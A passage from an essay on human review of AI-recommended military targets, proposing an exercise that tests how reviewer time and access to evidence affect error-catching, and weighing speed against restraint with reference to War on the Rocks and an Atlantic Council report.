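Much of the remaining dispute is factual. Timestamps from past strikes would show how often review caused the delay. To find out how much review is enough, trainers could plant wrong targets in an exercise and give reviewers 20 seconds, 90 seconds or ten minutes. Half of the reviewers would see only the recommendation, and the rest would also see the evidence behind it. If reviewers with ten minutes and the evidence caught no more errors than those with 20 seconds and only the recommendation, advocates of speed would have a strong point. If they caught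 many more, an army could weigh the additional errors caught against the delay.

It is much harder to test whether restraint helps to win wars. War on the Rocks claims that it does, because it holds alliances together and keeps the public's consent. Speed may also be dangerous in a crisis. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, prepared with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concludes from interviews, a workshop and scenarios that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for error, misperception and miscalculation. On the patrol ship, firing a minute earlier could save the crew if the boats are attacking, but if they belong to a neighbouring state's coastguard, it might deny them the time they needed to identify themselves.
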